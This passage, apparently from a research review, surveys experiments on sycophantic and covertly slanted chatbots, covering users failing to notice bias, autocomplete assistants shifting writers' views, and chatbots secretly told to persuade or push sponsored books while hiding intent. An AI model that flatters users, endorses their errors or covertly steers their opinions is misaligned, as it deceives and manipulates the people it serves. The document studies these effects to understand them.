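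Participants also described the model in their own words. Some called the sycophantic one "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, such comments were about equally common for both models. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the research, infers that users could not tell when the AI was being overly agreeable. That inference is too strong, because someone who never mentioned objectivity may still have thought the model was biased. But the researchers had fixed each model's verdict before the participant typed anything, so anyone who called either model objective was mistaken.

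Oddly, Cheng and colleagues' participants called the disapproving model objective no less often than the approving one, even though Rathje and colleagues' participants rated disagreeing chatbots as highly biased. One possible reason is that Rathje and colleagues asked about bias directly. Another is that people are used to attributing political disagreement to bias, whereas a chatbot has no obvious motive for siding with a user's relative in a personal dispute.

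Sycophancy may be more harmful when people believe the source is objective. In the second imagined-dispute experiment, 801 participants also rated the source's objectivity. Sycophancy did more to make those who gave high ratings surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. However, participants rated the source after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because they found its verdict convincing. The experiment also varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the source more when they thought it was human, but its reply had no greater influence on them.

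Even people who use both kinds of chatbot may not notice the difference. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 beginners in machine learning fix faulty programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the first, but 71% noticed no difference, and the group rated the two equally helpful and reliable. This was a small study of a technical task, but someone who gets bad advice about the death penalty doesn't even have a failing program as a sign that the advice was bad.

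### What happens when a chatbot puts accuracy first

A chatbot can resist agreeing without being hostile. Naveed and Fain created four personas by giving GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. One prompt told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Another called for mild sycophancy and a third for strong sycophancy, while the fourth persona had no special instructions. The researchers then had 200 Americans each talk to a randomly assigned persona about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

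On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first persona 0.78 points lower for respect than the uninstructed one, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one, possibly because it was already so agreeable.

These ratings contrast with how the personas performed on a separate factual test, in which a simulated user kept pressing them to accept a wrong answer:

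| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which opinion changed | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Uninstructed | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The personas did not differ detectably in how often participants changed their opinions. This doesn't contradict Rathje and colleagues, who had many more participants and found shifts of only a few points out of 100. Naveed and Fain used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so someone who became slightly more convinced would probably tick the same box. Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accuracy-first persona than to the uninstructed one, but the overall difference between personas narrowly missed statistical significance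 after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people saw the accuracy-first persona as biased. The questionnaire included an item on whether the chatbot had "considered multiple perspectives fairly", which is close to a measure of impartiality, but they report no results for it. Participants may also have disliked the persona's manner. Its prompt included instructions to be direct and brief and to "skip unnecessary praise", so it differed from the other personas in tone as well as in how readily it agreed.

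*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 83 students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot, which ran on the now very dated GPT-3.5, either supported whatever the participant argued, opposed it, or gave one argument for each side. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale, partly by judging whether the advice seemed "objective (i.e. no hidden agenda)". The balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, the agreeing one 5.17 and the opposing one 4.56.

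The least trusted chatbot changed the minds of 59% of participants, the highest share, compared with 31% for the balanced one. This result may not hold for a subject such as abortion, because Song and colleagues chose a topic that few people build their identity around.

One participant found the opposing chatbot unreliable because it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". The chatbot had instructions to oppose the user, so it switched sides when the user did. A sycophantic chatbot also changes sides because of its instructions or training, but much of that inconsistency is between different users' conversations, so no single user can see it.

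### Why people also prefer unslanted answers

People's preference for answers that agree with them seems to conflict with evidence that Americans rate answers higher when they look unslanted, and that people on both sides of an issue approve of balanced answers. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as the value they wanted from AI.

Differences in what participants did explain much of the conflict between the studies. Those who rated slant read anonymous answers to questions someone else had chosen. They had not told the chatbot their views, so no answer could single them out as wrong. In the sycophancy experiments, people stated a view or described a quarrel of their own, and the chatbot then judged it. Someone who has just defended gun control may take an argument against it as a rebuke, while a reader comparing two texts may see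 the same argument as one side of a debate.

The studies also differed in the alternatives they compared. Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with opposition, and Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. People who prefer agreement to opposition may still prefer balance to both. In Song and colleagues' experiment, which offered all three, participants trusted the balanced chatbot about as much as the agreeing one and clearly more than the opposing one.

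People may therefore sincerely want an impartial chatbot and still choose a sycophantic one, because it seems impartial to them. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by showing all participants the same answers, telling half that the answers were replies to a stranger and the other half that they were replies to the participant's own stated view.

### Why an ideal reasoner would also be misled

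Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that sycophancy would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and doesn't want to be told they are right, as long as that person assumes the chatbot's evidence is an impartial sample.

Their ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing some data d:

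p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is the reasoner's belief in h before seeing the data, p(d | h) is how likely the data would be if h were true, and p(d) is how likely the data are, averaged across all the hypotheses. An unbiased chatbot draws its data from the world as it is, so the reasoner gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the hypothesis the user has just stated, so it supplies the evidence one would expect if the user were right.

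Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Suppose also that 70% of studies would find job losses if it does, and 30% if it doesn't. In the model, people state a hypothesis with the same probability they assign to it, so 60 tell the chatbot that raising the minimum wage reduces employment and 40 tell it that it doesn't. The chatbot then shows each person ten studies that fit what they said.

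The 60 people typically see seven studies that found job losses and three that did not. By Bayes' rule, each study that found losses multiplies their odds by 70/30, and each of the others divides the odds by the same amount. Together, the ten studies multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. This raises their odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 44 to 1, or 98% confidence that jobs will be lost. The other 40 typically see three studies that found losses and seven that did not, and their confidence in job losses falls to 5%. The average across all 100 people is still about 60%, so they have learned nothing as a group, even though each person is now nearly certain.

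The average probability of each hypothesis stays the same whenever users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot selects data to fit. The chance of seeing any particular data is then p(d), the term the reasoner divides by in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when averaged over all possible conversations. Individual users still become more confident, because they keep receiving data selected to fit one hypothesis.

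The error comes from assuming that the chatbot is impartial. A reasoner who knew that it chose studies to please the user would expect seven studies in favour whether or not the minimum wage costs jobs. Those studies would then carry no information, so the reasoner would stay at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then a chatbot showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many other rules fit the first sequence, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot can support that guess with 8, 10, 12 or undermine it with 2, 8, 14, and both sequences fit the true rule.

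| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1, given no instructions on how to choose sequences, had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. Both chatbots were supposed to show only sequences that followed the true rule, so people could become overconfident without being told anything false.

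The results for random numbers may look somewhat better than they should, because 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it, the difference in confidence was large, but the difference in discovery was not statistically significant.

Batista and Griffiths point out that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and that people may hold political beliefs more firmly. The model also assumes there is a truth that unselected evidence would reveal. That assumption fits the question of whether executions deter murder better than the question of whether murderers deserve to die. On the second question, a chatbot selects arguments instead of data, and even a fair selection might not lead people to agree. But a user who hears only one side's arguments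 and believes they were fairly selected could still become more certain than all the arguments together would justify.

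## Failing to notice a built-in viewpoint

The ideal reasoner in Batista and Griffiths' model goes wrong because it mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source. A user who noticed that a chatbot favoured one side could try to correct for it. Much of the evidence on whether people notice comes from writing assistants, which suggest the next words as someone types. Most people who write with a heavily slanted assistant call its suggestions balanced, but how strongly this shows that they missed the slant depends on what counts as noticing.

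### What counts as noticing

Noticing that a chatbot's output favours a side (awareness of bias) is different from noticing that the chatbot has shifted one's own view (awareness of influence), and a person can do either without the other. A supporter of the death penalty may see that an assistant keeps arguing for abolition, yet not realise that its point about wrongful convictions has made her less sure of her view. Another user may say that the assistant changed his mind and still think it was even-handed.

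General suspicion of AI is different from noticing a slant. Someone who thinks all chatbots are left-wing will correctly call a left-leaning assistant biased, but would have said the same of a neutral one. People detect a slant only if they are more likely to report one when it is there than when it isn't. To measure detection, researchers therefore need a comparison group that does the same task with a neutral assistant.

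Suppose 100 people use a slanted assistant and 40 of them call it biased, while 25 out of another 100 say the same of a neutral assistant. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, 40% is the hit rate and 25% is the false-alarm rate. About 25 of the 40 people who complained about the slanted assistant would probably have complained anyway, so the slant accounts for only about 15 of the complaints. A newspaper that reported that 40% of users saw through the slanted assistant would be overstating how many noticed the slant.

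The theory also provides a measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each user forms an impression of how slanted the assistant is, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that people say "biased" when their impression passes some threshold. A real slant moves the whole curve upward, and d′ is the size of that move in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

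The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% is zero and smaller proportions are negative. In the example, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is about 0.42. If d′ were zero, users could not tell the two assistants apart. At 0.42, a randomly chosen user of the slanted assistant would have a stronger impression of slant than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for d′ is about 0.06 to 0.79.

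Unlike the hit rate, d′ does not rise just because people complain more readily. Suppose that after a scandal about AI bias, 60 of 100 users call the slanted assistant biased and 43 of 100 call the neutral one biased. The hit rate has gone up by half, but d′ is 0.43, almost the same as before, because users have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting a slant.

Researchers can also separate detection from suspicion by asking people what the bias was. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from an online catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and told some of the chatbots to steer people toward those. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Only 22.3%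 of the people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade reported bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. Among those who reported bias, an average of 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (68.0% when the chatbot hid its intent), compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Most people who failed to identify the sponsored books had not noticed any bias.

Salvi and colleagues' figures also imply that about 10% of participants reported bias when a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. If we treat that as a rough false-alarm rate, participants' sensitivity to bias (d′) was about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. Choosing a novel has little to do with values, but a political experiment could use the same method by asking participants which side an assistant favoured.

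### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first major test of whether users notice an assistant's built-in viewpoint on a public issue, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other group, why it is bad.

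According to 500 independent judges, essays written with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided essays to argue that social media is good, and those written with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains some of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But the difference remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

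The writers' opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (a standardised effect of 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way, with a standardised effect of 0.19.

Jakesch and colleagues then asked the people who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument.

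| Response | Assistant shared the user's view | Assistant opposed the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Assistant inspired or changed my argument | 34% | about 20% |

Even among users whose views the assistant opposed, more than half agreed that it was balanced. People who agreed with the assistant were less likely to notice its bias but more likely to say it had influenced them, presumably because they accepted more of its suggestions. Survey answers about whether users noticed bias are therefore a poor guide to whether they felt influenced, and vice versa.

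Nobody can calculate d′ from these results, because the comparison group had no assistant. If 10% of people would call even a neutral assistant unbalanced, the users who agreed with the slanted one did not detect its slant. The 30% may also include people who call anything they disagree with biased, as the hostile media effect would predict. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible could reasonably have answered either way. Some users saw a milder slant than the researchers intended, because the assistant supported its assigned side in 86% of the sentences it wrote in full but only 62% of those it completed for the user.

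The answers about influence are even harder to interpret, because researchers know how far the group's opinion moved but not which people changed their minds. The share who thought social media was good could have risen from 35% to 45% with only ten people in every hundred changing their answer. If so, most users who denied that the assistant had changed their opinion were right. Their denials are less convincing when applied to their essays, where the slant had a much larger effect. Because the question covered both thinking and argument, the answers can't show whether users failed to notice the influence.

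### A follow-up on five topics

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, several of them from the 2023 team, published two more experiments in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant in the second experiment ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic.

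Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view". The assistant completed it by saying that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The sentence reads as the participant's own opinion, although the participant wrote only the first three words.

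People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote without it. For the second experiment, the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, so they could see that people with the assistant had moved from their starting points while the control group had not. Jakesch and colleagues, by contrast, had only asked people afterwards what they used to think, and the assistant had slightly shifted even those recollections.

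Roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift opinions. But random assignment made only the whole groups comparable. The people who accepted nothing chose to do so, and they may have differed from the control group in other ways, for instance by being more confident writers.

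In the first experiment, another group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The list had a weaker effect on their views than the suggestions did, so information alone doesn't explain the whole shift. The comparison doesn't isolate why the suggestions had more effect, though. They appeared repeatedly, when the writer was looking for something to say, whereas people saw the list once and could then forget it.

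About three-quarters of the people who had the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Some of the remaining quarter would presumably have found fault with a neutral assistant too, so that share doesn't show how many people noticed the bias. It is also unclear whether noticing would have helped, because telling participants about the bias did not reduce its influence on them, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

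### Why people miss the slant

Writers may fail to notice an assistant's viewpoint because its suggestions soon feel like their own thoughts. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, then watched a replay of their session while an interviewer asked what they had been thinking. Many had accepted a sentence and then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Another denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

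Both writers could reject any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic. Two interviewees disliked a suggestion so much that they wanted to argue against it, which meant writing about its subject. Mor Naaman, a member of both co-writing teams, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

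Writers may also miss the slant because they are busy with the task. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and estimated that people with an assistant did spend at least 37 to 42 seconds, out of about four minutes, evaluating its suggestions. But the interviewees mostly described checking whether they agreed with each sentence. Every sentence can pass that check even if they all favour the same side. To notice the slant, a writer would have to think about what the assistant never suggests, which is difficult while writing an essay. One interviewee eventually trusted the assistant enough to accept sentences without reading them to the end.

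The suggestions may also seem reasonable because each one is reasonable on its own. One interviewee had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but went along with critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Similarly, the facts in the It-depends answer on the death penalty are true, but the answer is slanted by what it emphasizes and omits. Good prose probably also makes suggestions seem reasonable. Some interviewees took the assistant's polished sentences as a sign of expertise, and in the 2023 experiment only 15% of the users whose views the assistant opposed said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

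The experiments only partly separate these explanations. If people miss a slant because the view seems reasonable to them, those who already hold that view should miss it more often, and in the 2023 experiment they did. But the same difference would appear if opponents were quicker to complain, and a neutral assistant would have helped distinguish the two. If people miss the slant because they mistake the suggestions for their own thoughts, those who accept the most suggestions should be the least aware of influence. The 2023 results point the other way, since users who agreed with the assistant accepted more suggestions and reported more influence. Neither co-writing experiment varied how busy people were. Researchers could test whether distraction hides the slant by having some participants only read the suggestions that others had received while writing. If the readers were much better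 at telling slanted from neutral suggestions, distraction would be a likely cause.

The interviews suggest that all three explanations apply to some people, but 19 accounts can't establish how much each one matters. People can also be wrong about why they wrote something. A few interviewees noticed the slant. One, who used a favourable assistant, remarked on how positive its suggestions were and called it "skewed in its agenda". This person also disagreed with the assistant, which fits the pattern in the larger experiment.

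Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments could not identify why people's opinions shifted, and offered three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily afterwards. The second possibility would also help explain why people don't credit the assistant with the shift, because they would see the essay as evidence of what they already thought.

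People are better at noticing a chatbot's slant when its design makes the slant obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that relied mainly on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. Before the task, participants saw examples of each chatbot's outlets, such as MSNBC for one and Fox News for the other, and the chatbots marked their sources in blue or red. Most participants correctly perceived which way each chatbot leaned. In the first of the two studies, everyone used both chatbots, which made the contrast easier to see.

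Yet recognising the slant did not stop people from following the chatbots, even when the chatbots were wrong. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale. Following the chatbots was usually sensible, since they classified 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The result therefore doesn't show that people would follow an openly slanted chatbot on a question that facts can't settle.

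### Misreading a stated position

People can even be mistaken about whether a chatbot agrees with them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and explain their position on it. Participants then discussed it for up to four exchanges with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or for the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Afterwards they asked whether it had "mostly" agreed or disagreed. About a quarter of participants (26.6%) gave an answer that did not match the assigned position:

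| Chatbot spoke for | Assigned position | Participants who misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | Agree | 3.5% |
| Other party | Agree | 18.5% |
| Other party | Disagree | 37.2% |
| Participant's own party | Disagree | 46.4% |

These errors are surprising because the chatbot's instructions required it to state its position in the first sentence. For example, a chatbot that spoke for Democrats and disagreed with the participant was supposed to open by saying that it disagreed from the viewpoint of many Democrats. Kim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made the disagreement seem weaker. The instructions may also have contributed. Only the disagreeing chatbot was told that people underestimate how much they have in common with the other party, and asked to correct this misperception.

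Some of the participants counted as misreading the chatbot may have been right. Before the experiment, a member of the team read 100 replies from simulated conversations and judged that 97 clearly kept to the assigned party and position. But each reply answered only a single message. A chatbot that disagrees at first may concede points over several exchanges, and a participant who remembers how the conversation ended could fairly say that it mostly agreed.

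The party label seems to have led participants to expect agreement from their own party's chatbots, so they needed a stronger sign before reporting anything else. If every wrong answer is counted as the opposite one, participants recognized 53.6% of disagreements from own-party chatbots and mistook agreement for disagreement 3.5% of the time. For chatbots from the other party, the rates were 62.8% and 18.5%. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well people tell disagreement from agreement, were about 1.9 and 1.2. Participants were thus no worse at telling the two apart with own-party chatbots, even though they missed more disagreement from them. An ordinary chatbot has no party label, but a user who has come to expect its support might overlook polite disagreement in the same way.

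## How slanted conversations change what users believe

A chatbot influences a user when the user leaves a conversation with a different view than they would otherwise have held. Users are poor judges of whether this has happened, as the co-writing experiments showed, so researchers compare groups that had different conversations. The results depend on the chatbot's instructions.

In some experiments, researchers tell the chatbot to change the participant's mind. In others, they secretly give it a political slant and let participants ask it for information or advice. In a few, they don't assign it a side, so any influence must come from its default responses. The last two designs test how an embedded perspective affects people who aren't examining it. The first tests how far arguments can move people, which sets a rough upper limit on what a slant could do.

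### Opinions and budgets formed with a slanted chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested hidden slants on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. (Fisher also led the work arguing that full neutrality is impossible, with several of the same colleagues.) Participants knew they would be using AI language models, but not that some were biased. All used GPT-3.5, which is now dated. Hidden text before each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. The slants were strong. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

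In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure subjects. Conservatives usually support one of them, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. Participants then asked the chatbot about each subject and gave their opinions again. They mostly used it like a search engine. In about 81% of first messages, they asked what the subject was, and in about 6% they asked for the model's opinion.

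On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right as Democrats who used the neutral model. Republicans who used the conservative model did not shift detectably further right than those who used the neutral one, perhaps because they already agreed with the conservative model. The liberal model cut the odds of a larger rightward shift by more than half in both parties. On the liberal topics, the conservative model multiplied those odds by about four in both parties.

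The liberal model had no additional effect on liberal subjects, apparently because the neutral model had already moved subjects from both parties to the left. Someone who asks what the Lacey Act is and gets a fair description may come away approving of it, so neutral wording can still shift opinions. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, the results show only how much a slant adds to the effect of a neutral explanation.

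In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, veterans, education and welfare. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then set a final budget. The largest changes came when the chatbot opposed the participant's party. The table shows these as the average change in each category's share of the budget, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from members of the same party who used the neutral model.

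| Participants and chatbot | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5* | −5.7* | −2.7 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −6.6* | −1.8 | +5.0* | +3.4 |

In Fisher and colleagues' study, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so they were inviting advice rather than looking something up. The researchers had another AI model classify what the chatbots wrote. The slanted and neutral versions did not differ significantly in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but the conservative chatbot wrote more about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about a more equitable society.

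### Noticing the slant gave no measurable protection

Among participants who used a slanted chatbot, 54% in each party said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as much as those of participants who had not noticed the bias. The analysis did not account for whether users of the neutral model also called it biased, so the 54% may include some general suspicion of AI.

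Noticing a slant may still help despite this result. Only about 50 people in each party noticed, too few to reveal a modest benefit. People also answered the question about slant after the conversation, so those who noticed may have been the ones whose chatbot argued most bluntly. If bluntness made the chatbot more persuasive and noticing the slant made it less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

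Knowledge of AI looked slightly more promising. About a third of Democrats and almost half of Republicans said they knew more about AI than the general population. On the conservative subjects, Democrats who said they knew more shifted less to the right (p = 0.01), and in the budget task two differences came close to significance. Fisher and colleagues conclude that AI education might protect people. But they describe knowledge as a control variable. If they used it only as a control, the result shows that these Democrats ended up further left whichever model they had, not that a slanted model moved them less. People who know about AI also differ from others in education and many other ways. Random assignment avoids this problem, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that used it to test a short warning.

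### Models that nobody told to take a side

The slants in that experiment were much cruder than anything a major company is likely to sell. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence on models without an assigned slant. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, 695 registered voters discussed the two candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Another 240 wrote their own thoughts instead. Everyone divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the task. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but their answers favoured Biden whichever candidate the user supported.

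Support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points among those who talked to a chatbot. Compared with the writing group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This figure is more striking, but it is a change over time with no comparison group. It also counts anyone who gives a candidate more than 50 points as a full vote, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 added as much to the lead as one who moved to 100.

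Neutral participants moved toward Biden, from an average of 50 to 54.2, as did Trump supporters, from 8.1 to 10.6. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1, near the top of the scale. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, moved neutral participants the most and Trump supporters the least. Some Trump supporters complained of a left-wing chatbot and liked Biden less afterwards, while one who moved toward Biden praised the chatbot for being unbiased. An obvious slant may put opponents off, but the correlation among Trump supporters was weak enough to be due to chance.

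The experiment can't show that the slant caused the shift, because the writing group got no new information and even a balanced account of both candidates' policies might have helped Biden. To isolate the slant's effect, researchers need to compare models that lean in different directions.

Aldahoul and colleagues, who placed 43 models on the same political scale as legislators and voters, did this with newer models. The latest version of their work includes a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, they picked the models that had given the most liberal and the most conservative answers to survey questions. Participants had three minutes to discuss a proposal with one of these models, then said whether they supported or opposed it. The researchers instructed some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic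 and behave naturally.

Models that were not told to argue a side had no detectable effect on participants' beliefs, and the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. Telling the models to argue a side increased the effect by 10.6 percentage points. Participants moved an average of 3.5 points toward the model's side across all conversations, but this was due to the models that were told to argue a side.

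This is the best evidence so far on the default slant of recent models, and it is reassuring, but it has limits. Participants could only support or oppose a proposal, so the results would not show if someone became a little less sure. The main analysis rightly included participants who never sent the chatbot a message, which dilutes any effect. The models may also have shown little of their slant. A model that picks the liberal option on a survey may still describe gun control fairly when someone asks about it. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real users' political questions to several models, AI judges classified between 64% and 80% of each newer model's answers as neutral.

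### Defence spending and the case for entrenchment

Slanted chatbots could also harden opposition. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that this happened when 336 Americans discussed the military budget with a chatbot. One version favoured cuts, one favoured an increase and one was neutral. The hidden prompts told the two slanted versions to "persuasively convince" the user, so the study is a test of covert persuasion. Wise and colleagues instead present it as a test of framing alone, because the chatbots were supposed to use the same accurate facts.

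On a scale from 1 (cut spending substantially) to 8 (increase it substantially), users' preferences rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favoured an increase. They fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts. Only the change with the chatbot that favoured an increase differed significantly from the change with the neutral one (p = 0.009).

Wise and colleagues report that people with extreme views became entrenched when a chatbot opposed them. They count 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot as examples, because these participants ended up wanting more spending. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot did the same, and a difference of three people is weak evidence of a backlash.

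The evidence that liberals became entrenched is even weaker, since on the whole they moved toward the chatbot that disagreed with them. Of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured an increase, Wise and colleagues count 32 as cases of backfire, but these people kept the same rating while arguing forcefully against the chatbot. Only seven lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral chatbot, while 23 (37%) raised it, compared with 13% of liberals who used the neutral chatbot.

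Many of the liberals had started near the bottom of the scale, which left little room to measure a backlash. Some of their written comments became more emphatic, which may be a real effect that the scale missed. But an angry reply to a chatbot isn't the same as a more extreme opinion, and the experiment would need more people and a finer scale to distinguish them.

### How far a chatbot can move people, and for how long

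Chatbots instructed to persuade can change people's opinions considerably. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. Support rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. When chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, opposition rose by 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a campaign advertisement. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical participant read over 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from people spending longer on the subject. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

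The largest experiments so far suggest that chatbots persuade people mainly by supplying information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting models to produce relevant information quickly, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

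In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested 12 models around three elections and likewise concluded that facts and evidence matter. They forbade some chatbots to use facts or evidence, but Chen and colleagues object that the ban may make a chatbot worse in other ways too. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Participants also shifted less when the chatbot rebutted them, though those who were hard to convince may have provoked more rebuttals.

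If much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the information it gives, a slanted chatbot can change people's views by choosing which facts to mention, even if it doesn't sound like a campaigner. Consistent with this, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme only when the chatbots supplied facts.

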